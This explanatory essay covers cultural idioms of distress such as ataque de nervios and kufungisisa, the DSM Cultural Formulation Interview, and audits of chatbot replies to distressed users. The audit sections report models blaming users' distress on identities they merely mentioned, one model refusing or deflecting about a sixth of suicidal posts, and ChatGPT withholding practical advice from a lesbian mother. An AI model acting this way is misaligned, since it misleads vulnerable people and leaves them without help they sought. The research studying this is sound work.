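People in the Spanish-speaking Caribbean also commonly explain distress as nerves, which can bring on a sudden attack as well as wear out. During an *ataque de nervios*, or attack of nerves, a person under great stress loses control. They may scream, cry, tremble or hit out, and some people faint, have what looks like a seizure, feel detached from themselves or make suicidal gestures. The trigger is often something in the family, such as a death, a separation, a fight with a husband or child, or an accident the person has just seen. Many people remember little of the attack afterwards, but they usually return to normal quickly. *Ataque de Nervios as a Marker of Social and Psychiatric Vulnerability* (Guarnaccia, Lewis-Fernandez and colleagues, 2010) introduces the subject with this description, which comes from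 the fourth edition of the DSM.

A person who has an ataque isn't necessarily ill. Roche-Miranda, Subervi-Vázquez and Martinez (2023), in *Ataque de nervios*, call it a culturally normal response to overwhelming stress. Some people feel better after one and don't fear another, which may be why they never seek treatment. If someone has an ataque at a wake, the family may see it as grief, while a doctor who has never heard of ataques might suspect epilepsy or psychosis.

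American military doctors saw these episodes in Puerto Rican soldiers at the time of the Korean War. The symptoms reminded them of hysteria, and psychiatrists began to call them "Puerto Rican syndrome". The psychoanalyst Patricia Gherovici has objected that the name stigmatises a whole people. The name is also inaccurate, since Dominicans, Cubans and Mexicans report ataques too.

### A question added to a disaster survey

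In 1985 heavy rain caused floods and mudslides in Puerto Rico that killed about 180 people. Two years later, researchers interviewed 912 adults from across the island about the psychological effects, adding a question about ataques to the standard psychiatric interview. *The prevalence of ataques de nervios in the Puerto Rico disaster study* (Guarnaccia, Canino and colleagues, 1993) reports that about 15% of the participants, or roughly 140 people, said they had had one. Of these, 63% also met the criteria for at least one disorder in the study, and the rest met the criteria for none.

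A doctor who took every ataque for a symptom of mental disorder would therefore have been wrong about more than a third of these people, and one who put every ataque down to custom would have missed the disorders of the rest. The survey doesn't show whether any particular ataque was part of a disorder, because its question covered a person's whole life. Someone could have had an ataque at her mother's funeral and become depressed for other reasons ten years later. People who reported ataques were more likely to be female, older, less educated, and widowed, separated or divorced, so a doctor who looked only for a disorder might also have missed the circumstances that led to the ataque.

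A survey of 2,554 Latinos on the US mainland in 2002 and 2003 found a stronger link with disorder. Fifteen percent of Puerto Ricans had had an ataque, against 9.6% of Mexicans, 9% of Cubans and 7% of other Latinos. More than 80% of those who reported an ataque had met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder at some point in their lives, compared with less than a third of the whole sample. Suicidal symptoms were five times as common among those who reported one.

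Guarnaccia and colleagues heard of more ataques from people who were born in the United States or chose to be interviewed in English, although they had expected more from people with closer ties to Latino culture. They point to earlier findings that Latinos' mental health worsens the longer they live in the United States. The wording of the question may also have contributed. In Spanish, the interviewers asked about an "ataque de nervios", but in English they asked about a "nervous attack" during which the person felt totally out of control. An English speaker who had never heard of an ataque could have said yes because of a panic attack.

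### Why an ataque is not simply a panic attack

The DSM defines a panic attack as a sudden surge of fear or discomfort that peaks within minutes and brings at least four of 13 symptoms, such as a pounding heart, sweating, choking and a fear of dying. Panic disorder requires repeated unexpected attacks, followed by lasting worry about the next one or a change in behaviour to avoid it.

Some ataques fit these definitions. Researchers who interviewed 66 Dominican and Puerto Rican psychiatric patients in depth found that 36% of their ataques qualified as panic attacks. Between 17% and 33% qualified as panic disorder, depending on how the researchers measured the overlap. The ataques that qualified differed from the rest mainly in whether an upsetting event had provoked them and how fast they built up. Individual features of panic were common in ataques but usually didn't occur together.

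If a man's heart starts pounding on a bus for no apparent reason and he then avoids buses, he may well have panic disorder, even if he calls the attacks ataques. A woman who screams for half an hour after her husband says he is leaving, and feels calmer afterwards, probably doesn't have panic disorder, even if her heart was pounding too. A listener can't tell which it is from the name alone, because many Puerto Ricans regard most of their panic attacks as ataques, as Roche-Miranda and colleagues note.

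Another difference is dissociation, a sense of unreality or detachment that can include gaps in memory. *Dissociation, Childhood Trauma, and Ataque De Nervios Among Puerto Rican Psychiatric Outpatients* reports data on 29 women. Clinicians saw more dissociative symptoms in the patients who had ataques more often. Panic disorder was also more common in these patients, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made. The sample is too small to settle which link is stronger, but the results suggest that a leaflet on panic would leave out something important for a user who keeps losing stretches of time.

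How useful an ataque is as a warning sign also depends on who reports it. *Ataque de nervios and panic disorder*, a 1994 study of 156 Hispanic patients at an anxiety clinic, found no difference in diagnoses between the 70% who had had ataques and the 30% who hadn't. This doesn't contradict the surveys, because everyone at the clinic was already seeking help for anxiety. People who write to a chatbot about an ataque are also a self-selected group, so the 63% figure from Puerto Rico may not apply to them.

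### Forty-five studies of local concepts

*Cultural concepts of distress and psychiatric disorders* (Kohrt, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2014) pooled 45 studies with 18,782 participants, including Kleinman's study in Hunan. Nerve-related conditions were the most common subject. Others included *dhat*, a South Asian concern about losing semen, and *hwa-byung*, a Korean "fire illness" that people attribute to years of accumulated anger. For each diagnosis, the review compared the odds of having it between people with and without a local concept. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association.

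| Diagnosis | Studies | Participants | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 4 | 1,246 | 10.10 |
| Depression | 20 | 9,032 | 7.55 |
| General psychological distress | 9 | 6,658 | 5.39 |
| General anxiety | 16 | 8,211 | 5.06 |
| Panic | 9 | 6,158 | 4.48 |
| Somatoform disorders | 7 | 3,268 | 2.68 |

These ratios are large, but the concepts and the diagnoses are not interchangeable. The reviewers calculated that 61% of people with a local concept met the criteria for depression, and only 30% met those for panic. The weakest association was with somatoform disorders, in which physical complaints dominate. This fits poorly with the old idea that such concepts are mostly ways of turning distress into bodily symptoms.

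The true overlap is probably smaller than the table suggests. The reviewers rated none of the 45 studies high quality and 33 of them low or very low, and the better studies found weaker associations. Results also varied so much between studies that the averages mean little, except for general psychological distress.

One of the studies gives a good reason to ask people directly. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, researchers had local informants identify women who had a "syndrome of worry" and women who didn't. Of the 91 women the informants said had it, 41 agreed that they did. Of the 42 they said didn't have it, 20 agreed that they didn't. The informants did no better than chance, even though they lived in the same community as the women. A language model that guesses from a user's name or country has much less information than the informants had.

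A local term may also point to a physical illness. In Nepal, people use *jham-jham* for numbness and tingling. These symptoms were strongly associated with depression, but the researchers there traced them to physical problems, commonly a lack of vitamin B12. A chatbot that had learned only the association with depression would recommend therapy to someone who needed a blood test.

Little is known about treatment, because hardly any studies checked whether the local complaint had gone away by follow-up. In Nigeria, much as in Hunan, psychiatric medication improved patients' disorders, but their *ode ori*, or "hunter in the head", persisted. Culturally adapted psychotherapy did reduce ataques among Latina women.

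### From a glossary to an interview

DSM-IV, published in 1994, put ataque de nervios in an appendix with other culture-bound syndromes. It also gave clinicians an outline for a "cultural formulation", a written account of the patient's cultural identity, explanation of the illness, social surroundings and relationship with the clinician. The outline listed these topics without giving clinicians questions to ask. Bredström (2017), in *Culture and Context in Mental Health Diagnosing*, reports that the experts who prepared the next edition thought the outline had done little to help clinicians in consultations.

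DSM-5 divided cultural concepts of distress into three kinds, and an ataque can be any of them. As a cultural syndrome, it is a group of symptoms that people recognise as belonging together, such as screaming, trembling and memory loss after bad news. As an idiom of distress, it is a way for people to let others know they have reached their limit. As a cultural explanation, it is a way of explaining the outburst as the result of nerves. A listener needs to know which of these the speaker means in order to ask the right questions. For a syndrome, these are about what happens during an attack; for an idiom, what is going on at home; and for an explanation, what might strengthen or calm the nerves.

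The new name is sometimes used with the old definition. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Concepts of Distress*, a textbook chapter, supports the change but still describes these concepts as symptoms that make up a recognisable disease "only within a specific society or culture".

DSM-5 also turned the outline into the Cultural Formulation Interview, which has 16 open questions in four domains. The interview descends from Kleinman's eight questions, which ask patients what they call the problem, what caused it, why it started when it did, what it does to them, how severe it is and how long it will last, what they fear most, what difficulties it has caused, and what treatment they want and hope to gain from.

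The first three questions define the problem. The clinician asks what brings the patient in, how the patient would describe the problem to family or friends, and what troubles them most about it. If the patient gives only a diagnosis or a list of symptoms, the clinician asks, "How would *you* describe your problem?" Later questions have a blank where the clinician inserts the patient's own term, so someone who came in about an ataque will hear, "What do you think are the causes of your ataque?"

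Seven questions cover causes, surroundings and identity. The clinician asks what the patient thinks is causing the problem and what their family, friends or community think, then what support makes it better and what stresses make it worse. In the last three questions, the clinician asks which parts of the patient's background or identity matter most to them, whether any of these affect the problem, and whether any cause other difficulties.

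The next three questions ask what the patient has done to cope, what help they have sought from doctors, healers or anyone else, and what has kept them from getting help. The final three ask what help the patient would find most useful now, what help other people have suggested, and whether the patient worries that the clinician will misunderstand them because of their different backgrounds or expectations.

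Compared with Kleinman's list, the interview has much more about relatives, identity and earlier treatment, and less about how the sickness works and how long it will last. Supplementary modules cover some of what is missing. The answers to the 16 questions don't establish whether the patient's explanation is correct, and the clinician still has to examine the patient and make a diagnosis.

### Do the questions help?

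In 2017 the psychiatrist Roberto Lewis-Fernández and colleagues published the results of the interview's international field trial, in which 75 clinicians tried it with 318 outpatients in six countries. Clinicians and patients generally found it feasible, acceptable and useful. Clinicians rated its feasibility lower than patients did, but their ratings rose after their first interview, and later interviews took less time. The trial shows that busy clinicians can learn to use the questions. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the interview improved diagnosis or helped patients recover sooner.

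There is little evidence on outcomes. *Approaching “highly sensitive person” as a cultural concept of distress* (Ioannou, Olsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which the interview may have helped clinicians identify symptoms of certain disorders in patients who were not native speakers of the local language. The paper's own study covers three patients.

Earlier research had mostly looked at Western-trained clinicians with patients whose ideas of illness were not Western, so the team examined a Western concept in a Western clinic. Their study is therefore a useful test of the criticism that the DSM treats culture as something other people have. Bredström finds an open, changing idea of culture in the chapter that contains the interview, and a much cruder one in the chapters on diagnosis, which still generalise about "Latin Americans" and "Cambodians". Her best example is panic disorder.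 Shortness of breath counts towards the four required symptoms, while uncontrollable screaming or crying is "culture-specific" and doesn't count. In an earlier leaflet, the American Psychiatric Association had treated the two alike, describing crying as a symptom of panic in some cultures and difficulty breathing as a symptom in others.

She is right that the manual treats one group's symptoms as the standard. But if screaming and crying counted, more ataques would qualify as panic attacks, including some that are ordinary grief, and the people affected might not welcome that.

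Bredström also worries that clinicians will ask about context only when the patient looks foreign. She gives the example of an undocumented migrant who worries constantly after an immigration raid. A clinician who didn't know about the raid might call the worry excessive. A Swede with an abusive landlord could have the same problem, but none of the manual's examples would prompt a clinician to use the interview with her.

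Ioannou and colleagues tried the interview in Gothenburg with three native Swedish speakers who had bipolar disorder and called themselves "highly sensitive persons". The American psychologist Elaine Aron introduced this term in the 1990s for people who, in her theory, are born with a stronger response to noise, emotion and other stimuli. The idea has inspired popular books, online communities and specialist therapists, although critics find it vague and hard to distinguish from traits psychologists already measure.

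The first patient, a woman in her twenties, had been hospitalized against her will for mania and psychosis. She saw this as a breakdown caused by her sensitivity, and believed that a highly sensitive person couldn't have a mental disorder. She had stopped taking lithium. The interview didn't change her mind about medication, and she left the clinic after two more visits.

The second, a man in his fifties, had done well on lithium for two decades until he read a book about high sensitivity and stopped taking it. He became severely depressed, with psychotic symptoms, and was hospitalized. During the interview he argued that sensitivity was the main cause of his bipolar disorder. His clinician tried to connect the two explanations, and the man agreed to take lithium alongside the lifestyle changes he thought his sensitivity required. He stayed on it and had no further episodes for at least two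 years.

The third patient, a woman in her thirties, already took her medication and largely shared her psychiatrist's view of the illness. She told friends she was "highly sensitive" because the word "bipolar" put them off. She didn't mind doctors saying "bipolar", as long as nobody outside the consultation heard it.

All three patients had used the same phrase, and only the interview revealed that they meant different things by it. For the first it was a syndrome and an identity, for the second a cause, and for the third a more acceptable term. An assistant could safely use the phrase with the third woman without further discussion, but doing so with the first might help her dismiss a dangerous illness.

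The study supports using the interview with patients of any background. It is much weaker evidence that the interview improves treatment. All three patients said the interview had made the consultation easier, but they were speaking to a team that included their own clinician. The man who went back on lithium was already recovering, and insight into bipolar disorder often returns as an episode ends, so he might have agreed to take it without the interview.

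### Two turns in a chat

Developers are already building language models that conduct psychiatric interviews, but with a different aim. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi et al., 2026) describes a system in which one model interviews a person in up to 16 exchanges and a second suggests ICD-11 diagnoses from the transcript for an expert to review. The interviewing model chooses its questions and keeps notes under five headings: evidence, topics covered, unresolved issues, possible diagnoses and a plan for the next few questions. The person's own explanation of the problem could go under evidence, but there is no separate heading for it.

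The team tested the system in Persian with 101 volunteers. In 79.6% of its interviews, the system agreed with two psychologists on whether the transcript supported any diagnosis, compared with 65.4% for a model with simpler instructions. Each group had only about 50 people, so the gap could be due to chance. The option to suggest no diagnosis is valuable because people like the 37% in Puerto Rico would need it. But the team also tested the system on simulated patients, all drawn from clinical records that included a diagnosis. Tuning an interviewer on such patients gives it no practice with people who have had an ataque but have no disorder.

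An assistant in an ordinary chat has a more modest task, and its users have much less patience for questions. Answering all 16 would feel like filling out an intake form. The assistant should skip questions the user has already answered and those whose answers wouldn't change its reply.

Suppose a user writes, "I had an ataque at my brother's wake. I was screaming and I don't remember half of it. My sister says I need to see a doctor." The message already covers what happened, what the user calls it, what set it off and what a relative suggests. The three identity questions would probably seem intrusive, and the assistant doesn't need to know where the user is from to help.

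In its first reply, the assistant could say it is sorry about the brother, use the word "ataque", and ask what troubles the user most about it. It should also ask two questions that aren't in the interview, whether the user fainted, shook as in a seizure or got hurt, and whether they have had any thoughts of killing themselves. Suicidal symptoms are common enough among people who report ataques to justify asking, and a first seizure or unexplained faint needs a medical check whatever the family calls it.

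The second reply depends on the user's answer. If the user is mostly ashamed of having screamed at an aunt, the assistant can ask what help would be most useful now, and may end up helping with an apology. It can say that many people have an ataque after a death and that a single one doesn't mean they have a disorder. If the user says the attacks now come at work too, the assistant should ask what they think is causing them and whether anything happens just beforehand. If the attacks have no apparent trigger and leave the user dreading the next one, that is a good reason to mention panic disorder, explain that it is treatable, and agree with the sister about the doctor.

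## When a model explains distress by the identity a user mentions

The user who had an ataque at the wake never said where they were from, and an assistant could help without knowing. Other users do say who they are, often opening with "I'm gay", "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm a teacher". The assistant then has to decide how that identity relates to the problem, if at all. The researchers who gave language models Chinese, Japanese and Indian personas with depression saw it as a failure when nationality made little difference to the answers. *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests for the opposite failure, in which a model blames the distress on an identity that the user mentioned but didn't connect with it.

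### One sentence added to a post

They collected 807 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Of these, 654 expressed such thoughts, and 153 described loneliness or lack of love but no suicidal thoughts. They also took 500 social media posts about self-harm from a second dataset. They left out any post that already mentioned the writer's sexual orientation, gender identity, race, religion, disability or immigration status.

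They then made 16 versions of each post. One was the original, and the others began with an extra sentence, "I'm [identity]." Nine of these named a marginalised identity: gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans, Black, Latino, Muslim, disabled or immigrant. Four named a majority identity: straight, cisgender (not trans), White or Christian. The last two added "I'm a student" or "I'm a teacher", to show the effect of disclosing anything personal.

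Six models answered every version: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3.8-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and MedGemma, a small medical model from Google. Each answered under two prompts, one a plain instruction to be helpful and empathetic and the other a longer protocol the team wrote with a clinician. This produced about 250,000 replies, so the team used another model, GPT-5-nano, to judge them.

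The main measure was "distress attribution". A reply counts if it says or hints that the writer's identity is causing their distress when nothing in the post makes that link. Telling a lesbian writer that she is lonely because she is a lesbian counts, but giving her the number of an LGBTQ+ helpline doesn't.

One of the researchers checked the judge on 50 replies, half of which it had flagged for attribution. The researcher agreed with 24 of the 25 flags and found no attribution in the other 25 replies. The flags seem reliable, but the check is much weaker evidence of how many attributions the judge missed. If 2% of the unflagged replies contained one, a sample of 25 would still include none about 60% of the time. The judge also flagged 0.6% of the replies to suicidal posts with no added sentence, where the writer had disclosed no identity to blame, so differences of less than a percentage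 point don't mean much.

### Similar safety, different explanations

With the plain prompt, the models responded to danger similarly for marginalised and majority writers. Phi-4-mini explicitly recognised the risk of suicide in about half of its replies and Gemini in at least 96%. Within each model, the rates for the two groups differed by less than two percentage points. The same was true of how often each model gave a crisis line. Refusal rates differed by at most two points in all but one comparison.

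The explanations changed more. Gemini attributed distress to identity in 4.6% of its replies to suicidal posts that mentioned a marginalised identity, compared with 0.5% for posts that mentioned a majority identity. For the self-harm posts, the figures were 8.7% and 0.3%. Qwen's results were almost the same. GPT-4o-mini, Llama and MedGemma also attributed distress to marginalised identities more often, but the gap was only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Phi-4-mini hardly ever attributed distress to identity.

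Gemini was also the best of the six models at recognising suicide risk, and its replies had the fewest problems on a 29-item checklist of risks in mental health support. A developer who tested only for safety would have picked it without noticing how it explained people's distress. Phi-4-mini's good result is less impressive than it looks, because about one in six of its replies to suicidal posts refused to engage or offered only generic reassurance, which left little room for a wrong explanation.

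The next table pools results from the six models under the plain prompt. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of replies that attributed the distress to the added identity. The last column shows the percentage of replies to self-harm posts that offered a resource for people with that identity, such as a helpline for trans people.

| Added identity | Suicidal posts | Other distress | Self-harm posts | Resource offered |
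|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant | 5.1 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 2.9 |
| Trans | 3.5 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 27.5 |
| Disabled | 1.4 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Black | 2.1 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 11.6 |
| Gay | 1.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 26.6 |
| Latino | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Muslim | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 15.5 |
| Student | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Straight | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Immigrants fared worst. Gemini attributed their distress to being an immigrant in 14% of its replies to suicidal posts and 34% of its replies to self-harm posts. Yet the models seldom told immigrants about organisations that help immigrants. With Muslim writers, the models attributed distress to identity less often but mentioned a relevant organisation more often. The models may be repeating what is common in their training text, which probably has many stories of unhappy migration and mentions of LGBTQ+ helplines.

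Attribution was more common for the posts without suicidal thoughts, perhaps because a model devotes more of its reply to explanation when it isn't responding to an emergency. Most conversations about personal troubles are presumably more like these posts, so the higher rates may be closer to what ordinary users get, although they come from only 153 posts.

"I'm a student" is as much of a hint about why someone is distressed as "I'm an immigrant", since students have well-known worries about exams and money. Yet no model blamed being a student in more than 1.4% of its replies. This weakens one possible defense of the models, which is that people rarely begin a plea for help with an irrelevant fact, so a human reader might also take "I'm an immigrant" as a hint.

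A smaller study, *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (Callihoo, Singh and colleagues, 2026), found a similar asymmetry in ChatGPT 5.3. The researchers took 50 questions that people had sent to counsellors and asked each one with no stated identity, as a straight person and as an LGBTQIA+ person. ChatGPT mentioned the identity when answering 39 of the 50 LGBTQIA+ versions and two of the straight ones. Mentioning it may be harmless, but in nine of the LGBTQIA+ versions ChatGPT dwelt on it unnecessarily. When a gay man asked why he no longer laughed, it told him that many gay men use humour as a social shield. The researchers ran each version three times and counted a behaviour if it appeared even once, so their figures aren't comparable with the larger audit's.

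One user seems to have missed out on an answer because she mentioned her sexuality. A mother asked ChatGPT how to help her daughter, who had severe depression and obsessive thoughts. When the mother said she was a lesbian, ChatGPT comforted her in all three runs and offered practical advice only as a follow-up. It didn't do this when she asked the same question without that detail.

### What the clinicians' protocol changed

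Under the protocol, attribution fell to 0.3% on the Reddit posts and 0.8% on the self-harm posts, and between 93% and 100% of replies included a crisis resource. That is a large improvement for a change of prompt, but the protocol never mentions identity. For a writer in crisis, it calls for a reply of under about 150 words that expresses concern, gives emergency numbers and encourages the writer to contact someone they trust. It forbids general advice, coping exercises and explanations of mental illness. The models probably stopped wrongly attributing distress to identity because they had almost stopped explaining distress at all.

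This is fine in an emergency, when a person doesn't need an explanation of their distress. It is less useful for a lonely person who wants to understand why they feel so bad. The protocol also didn't work equally well for everyone. On suicidal posts with "I'm disabled", Qwen still made an attribution in 2.8% of its replies, and MedGemma's rate rose slightly, from 1.4% to 1.8%.

### Compassionate othering

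Changing only the identity stated in a post can change how the model explains the writer's distress. One writer had lied to a therapist about suicidal thoughts, was struggling not to self-harm after an operation, and was worried about the rent and a relationship. When the post began with "I'm White", the model acknowledged the surgery, the depression, the financial worries and the relationship. When it began with "I'm an immigrant", the model wrote almost the same sentence but replaced the financial worries with "your immigration status". Another writer was suicidal and worried about a husband's reaction. The model told this writer they were carrying shame about their emotions when the post said "straight", and about their bisexuality when it said "bisexual".

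Both replies sound kind, which makes the substitution harder to notice. The writer in the first pair had said what was wrong, and the model gave a different explanation. Someone behind on the rent may need an emergency grant or a letter to the landlord, and a remark about immigration status doesn't lead to either. A person who feels misunderstood may also stop writing, which is especially serious if they are suicidal. Goel and colleagues didn't ask any users how such replies affect them, so these harms are plausible but unmeasured. Some of these explanations might be correct, because a model can guess right without evidence.

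Their name for the pattern comes from research on medical training. "Othering" means treating someone as a different kind of person from oneself, and it usually suggests hostility. In *Compassionate Othering*, Bauer, Wienke and Führer (2024) found a sympathetic form of it among 124 medical students in Germany. Each student continued a story about a 22-year-old man who sees a doctor about abdominal pain. In one version, the man had fled to Germany a year earlier.

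The students described friendly treatment of the refugee about twice as often as of the other patient, and they described only the other patient as difficult. But more than 80% of the stories about the other patient included a diagnosis, compared with about half of those about the refugee. When the students decided that the pain was psychosomatic, they attributed the other patient's pain to stress at work or in his studies, and the refugee's to his flight and its aftermath, never to an exam.

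The patients were fictional, and the students might treat real ones differently. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the opening line gave the students a striking fact about one man and nothing about the other. Bauer and colleagues suggest that it might have been better to mention a hobby for the second man. The "student" and "teacher" versions in the language model audit serve much the same purpose as that hobby would.

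Experienced therapists show a milder version of the same tendency. In *Microaggressions towards lesbian and transgender women* (Anzani, Sacchi and Prunas, 2021), 135 Italian psychotherapists heard a recording of an actress describing panic. She played a straight, lesbian or trans client, and only the first phrase differed between versions. The therapists rated the relevance of possible questions from 1 to 7. Questions about sexual identity, such as how she had experienced discovering it, averaged 3.34 for the straight client, 4.11 for the lesbian client and 4.64 for the trans client.

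The researchers class these questions as microaggressions, or small everyday slights. That seems harsh for some of them, because a client can simply answer that her sexuality has nothing to do with it. If a model asserts a cause, she has to contradict it. The ratings of ordinary clinical questions are at least as worrying. The therapists rated these questions, such as how often the attacks came, as slightly less relevant for the trans client than for the straight one, although both had described the same panic.

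### When discrimination is the cause

A model that never connected distress with identity would fail many people too. In *Prejudice, Social Stress, and Mental Health in Lesbian, Gay, and Bisexual Populations*, Meyer (2003) reviewed evidence that these groups have more mental disorders than heterosexual people. He explained the difference by "minority stress", the strain that stigma adds to the troubles everyone has, such as losing a job or a loved one. It includes violence and discrimination, the expectation of rejection, the effort of hiding one's orientation, and the shame of believing what prejudiced people say. In a Sacramento survey he cites, about a fifth of the women and a quarter of the men had been victims of crimes related to their sexual orientation.

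Silence about marginalisation can do harm. *I'm Not Here to Teach You How to Be Gay*, a study of couple therapy, counts denying a person's experience of marginalisation as itself a slight, and notes that slights in therapy are associated with worse results. But it also reports that trans clients complain of therapists who overemphasise gender dysphoria, the distress that can come from a mismatch between body and gender. Meyer similarly says that people feel threatened both when others categorise them by a group that is irrelevant to the situation and when others deny a group membership that is relevant.

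Minority stress theory explains differences between groups, and an assistant can't use it to determine why one person is unhappy. If 10% of straight people and 20% of gay people were depressed, and prejudice caused the entire difference, half of the depressed gay people would have been depressed anyway. An assistant that always blamed prejudice would be wrong about that half. The theory also allows for variation within a group. Meyer notes that an identity that seems prominent to observers is often less prominent to the person who has it, and that it can be a source of support as well as stress.

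Asking about specific incidents isn't always enough, either. *Supporting sexual minority adolescents*, a study of therapists, reports that some critics of the theory think a lack of safety explains more than stress does. A gay teenager who hasn't been bullied may still have no one he feels safe with, and would truthfully answer no if an assistant asked whether anyone had mistreated him.

### Culture as a list of traits

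Doctors had a similar argument about culture. By the early 2000s, many American medical schools and hospitals were teaching "cultural competence", or how to treat patients from different backgrounds. In *Anthropology in the Clinic*, Kleinman and Benson (2006) objected that this training often reduced culture to a list of traits, with dos and don'ts for each ethnic group. They give the example "Chinese eat pork, Jews don't", and point out that millions of Chinese people are vegetarian or Muslim, and that one of the two writers is a Jew who loves pork.

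Their main case is an HIV-positive Mexican man in California whose wife had died of AIDS. His four-year-old son also had the virus, but he kept missing the boy's appointments. The clinicians assumed that he had a radically different understanding of the disease and called in an anthropologist, who found that the man understood HIV and its treatment almost completely. He drove a bus for very low pay, often late at night, and had no time to bring the boy in as often as the doctors wanted.

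The clinicians had made the same mistake as the model that focused on immigration status instead of the rent. They meant to respect the man's culture, but they guessed at it and missed a problem that a different appointment time might have solved. A language model is especially prone to this mistake because it learns associations between groups and traits from its training text. Telling it to be "culturally sensitive" could make the mistake more likely if it responds by using more of those associations.

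In another of their cases, culture did matter. A 24-year-old exchange student from Beijing had improved on treatment for depression and anxiety but then refused to see her American clinicians. Her family had a hospitalised relative and greatly feared mental illness, and she could not accept the words "depressive disorder". The clinicians resumed contact with her using the label "neurasthenia", which she had told the anthropologist was the term used in China. Kleinman and Benson warn that not all Chinese patients are like her and that many now accept a diagnosis of depression.

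A clinician could not have told from nationality whether the bus driver or the student had a cultural problem, so someone had to ask. Kleinman and Benson would begin by asking whether ethnicity matters to the patient at all, and they prefer "What do you call this problem?" to "What do Mexicans call this problem?" They complain that nobody has shown that cultural competence improves care, but they support their own method with cases rather than a trial. Still, their method can reveal a wrong assumption before anyone acts on it. They also admit that attention to cultural difference can make patients feel singled out, which is a reason for an assistant not to question every user who mentions an identity.

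A better reply to the post about the rent would respond to the suicidal thoughts first, without offering any theory of them. It would then keep to the troubles the writer listed (the operation, the rent and the relationship) and ask which is weighing on them most. The assistant can add that they are welcome to say if being an immigrant makes any of this harder, because someone who expects dismissal may not raise the subject again. If the landlord has threatened to report the writer to the immigration authorities, they need legal advice as well as money. If they have simply been off work since the operation, the assistant can help them find out about sick pay.

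## Thinking too much: a Zimbabwean term used as the basis of treatment

The Friendship Bench, a treatment programme in Zimbabwe, also begins by asking people which trouble weighs on them most. An older woman with a few days' training helps each visitor list their problems and choose one to work on. The programme draws on research into the Shona word *kufungisisa*, "thinking too much", and its health workers use that word with patients. It did very well in a randomised trial, but the trial tested the whole programme, and the vocabulary was only one part of it. The result therefore doesn't show that people recover better when someone treats them in their own terms.

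### What people mean by kufungisisa

In 1991 and 1992, the psychiatrist Melanie Abas went to Glen Norah, a poor district of Harare. Her team found no Shona word equivalent to "depression", but traditional healers and health workers described distress that sounded much like it, most often called kufungisisa, or "thinking too much" (CNN, 2018). This was evidence against an older view that depression was a product of Western civilisation and didn't occur in the highlands of Zimbabwe. *Defeating depression in the developing world* describes depressed patients who came with pains, dizziness and weakness, and who also complained of thinking too much, lost sleep, sadness and loss of interest.

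The word can refer to a cause or a symptom. A woman might say that thinking too much about money has given her headaches, or that she must be ill because she can't stop thinking. In *Kufungisisa (thinking too much)* (1995), Patel, Simunyu and Gwanzura report that patients and the people who treat them connect thinking too much with mental, social and spiritual distress. In *Depression in developing countries* (2001), Patel, Abas and colleagues report that most depressed people in Zimbabwe blame their symptoms on thinking too much, a supernatural cause and social pressures. Those pressures are often severe. Hunger in the past month, for instance, made people more likely to become depressed and to stay depressed.

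The 1995 research linked kufungisisa strongly to mental illness without psychosis, but not to depression or anxiety in particular. The researchers thought "feeling stressed" was the nearest English phrase. GACD's *The Friendship Bench*, a case study of the programme, calls kufungisisa a local equivalent of anxiety and depression. That translation is convenient for an international audience, but it is more precise than the original word. The word's vagueness may not matter much in a clinic, because Patel and colleagues found that depression and anxiety occurred together so often in Zimbabwe that separate diagnoses were of limited use.

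Similar phrases exist in many languages. *"Thinking a Lot" Among the Khwe of South Africa* notes that DSM-5 lists kufungisisa and that more than 130 studies from around the world have reported on "thinking too much", although few were designed to study it. Assuming that the phrase means the same thing in all those places would be a category fallacy, just as it would be for a diagnosis.

### A questionnaire built from Shona terms

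Clinics needed a quick way to find people in distress. *The Shona Symptom Questionnaire* (1997) describes how researchers in Harare drafted 56 questions from idioms of distress they had collected in interviews and from a World Health Organization questionnaire. They put these to 302 people at primary care clinics. A hundred counted as cases, because both a care provider and a psychiatric interview had identified a disorder. The researchers kept the 14 questions that best predicted who was a case. Scores run from 0 to 14, and higher scores mean more symptoms.

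Patel and colleagues later described the final questions as "remarkably similar" to those in Western depression questionnaires. The Shona and WHO questionnaires also classified more than 80% of clinic patients the same way. The researchers took this as a sign that the symptoms are fairly universal. The selection method may also have contributed to the similarity, because a Western psychiatric interview helped determine which of the local words were kept. If a healer recognised a form of distress that the interview did not detect, the patient was not counted as a case, so questions about that distress were less likely to stay in the questionnaire.

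The questionnaire also needs checking when it is used in a new place. Ceccolini, Dambi and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of Shona Symptom Questionnaire (SSQ-14)*, tested it in Zanzibar alongside two American questionnaires. Most people there speak Swahili, so a list of Shona complaints is as foreign there as the other two.

### What happens on the bench

In 2005 Zimbabwe had six psychiatrists for 12 million people. One of them, Dixon Chibanda, lost a young patient to suicide because her family couldn't afford the bus fare to the hospital, according to Health Policy Watch's *How A Wooden Bench And 14 Grandmothers Helped Transform Mental Health Care* (2026). He started the Friendship Bench the next year, after people in a Harare community asked for free mental health care. *Lay-delivered talk therapies for adults affected by humanitarian crises* reports that state violence had recently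 destroyed many homes and livelihoods in the area.

The first therapists already worked for the city as health promoters. People call them *ambuya utano*, or "grandmother health providers". *Grannies on friendship bench help Zimbabweans deal with mental health issues* (Africanews, 2024) reports that Zimbabweans traditionally took their troubles to grandmothers, but the custom had declined as people moved to cities and extended families broke up. The programme's Shona name, *Chigaro Chekupanamazano*, means "bench to sit on to exchange ideas", which describes the treatment better than the English name.

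*'Opening up the mind'* (Abas, Bowers and colleagues, 2016) describes how a visit works. The health workers give talks on stress, depression and thinking too much to people waiting at the clinic. Some listeners come to the bench themselves, and nurses send others. The health worker asks about the visitor's circumstances and problems, goes through the Shona questionnaire and checks for dangers such as suicidal thoughts. She may then give only some advice, start a course of therapy, or call in her supervisor.

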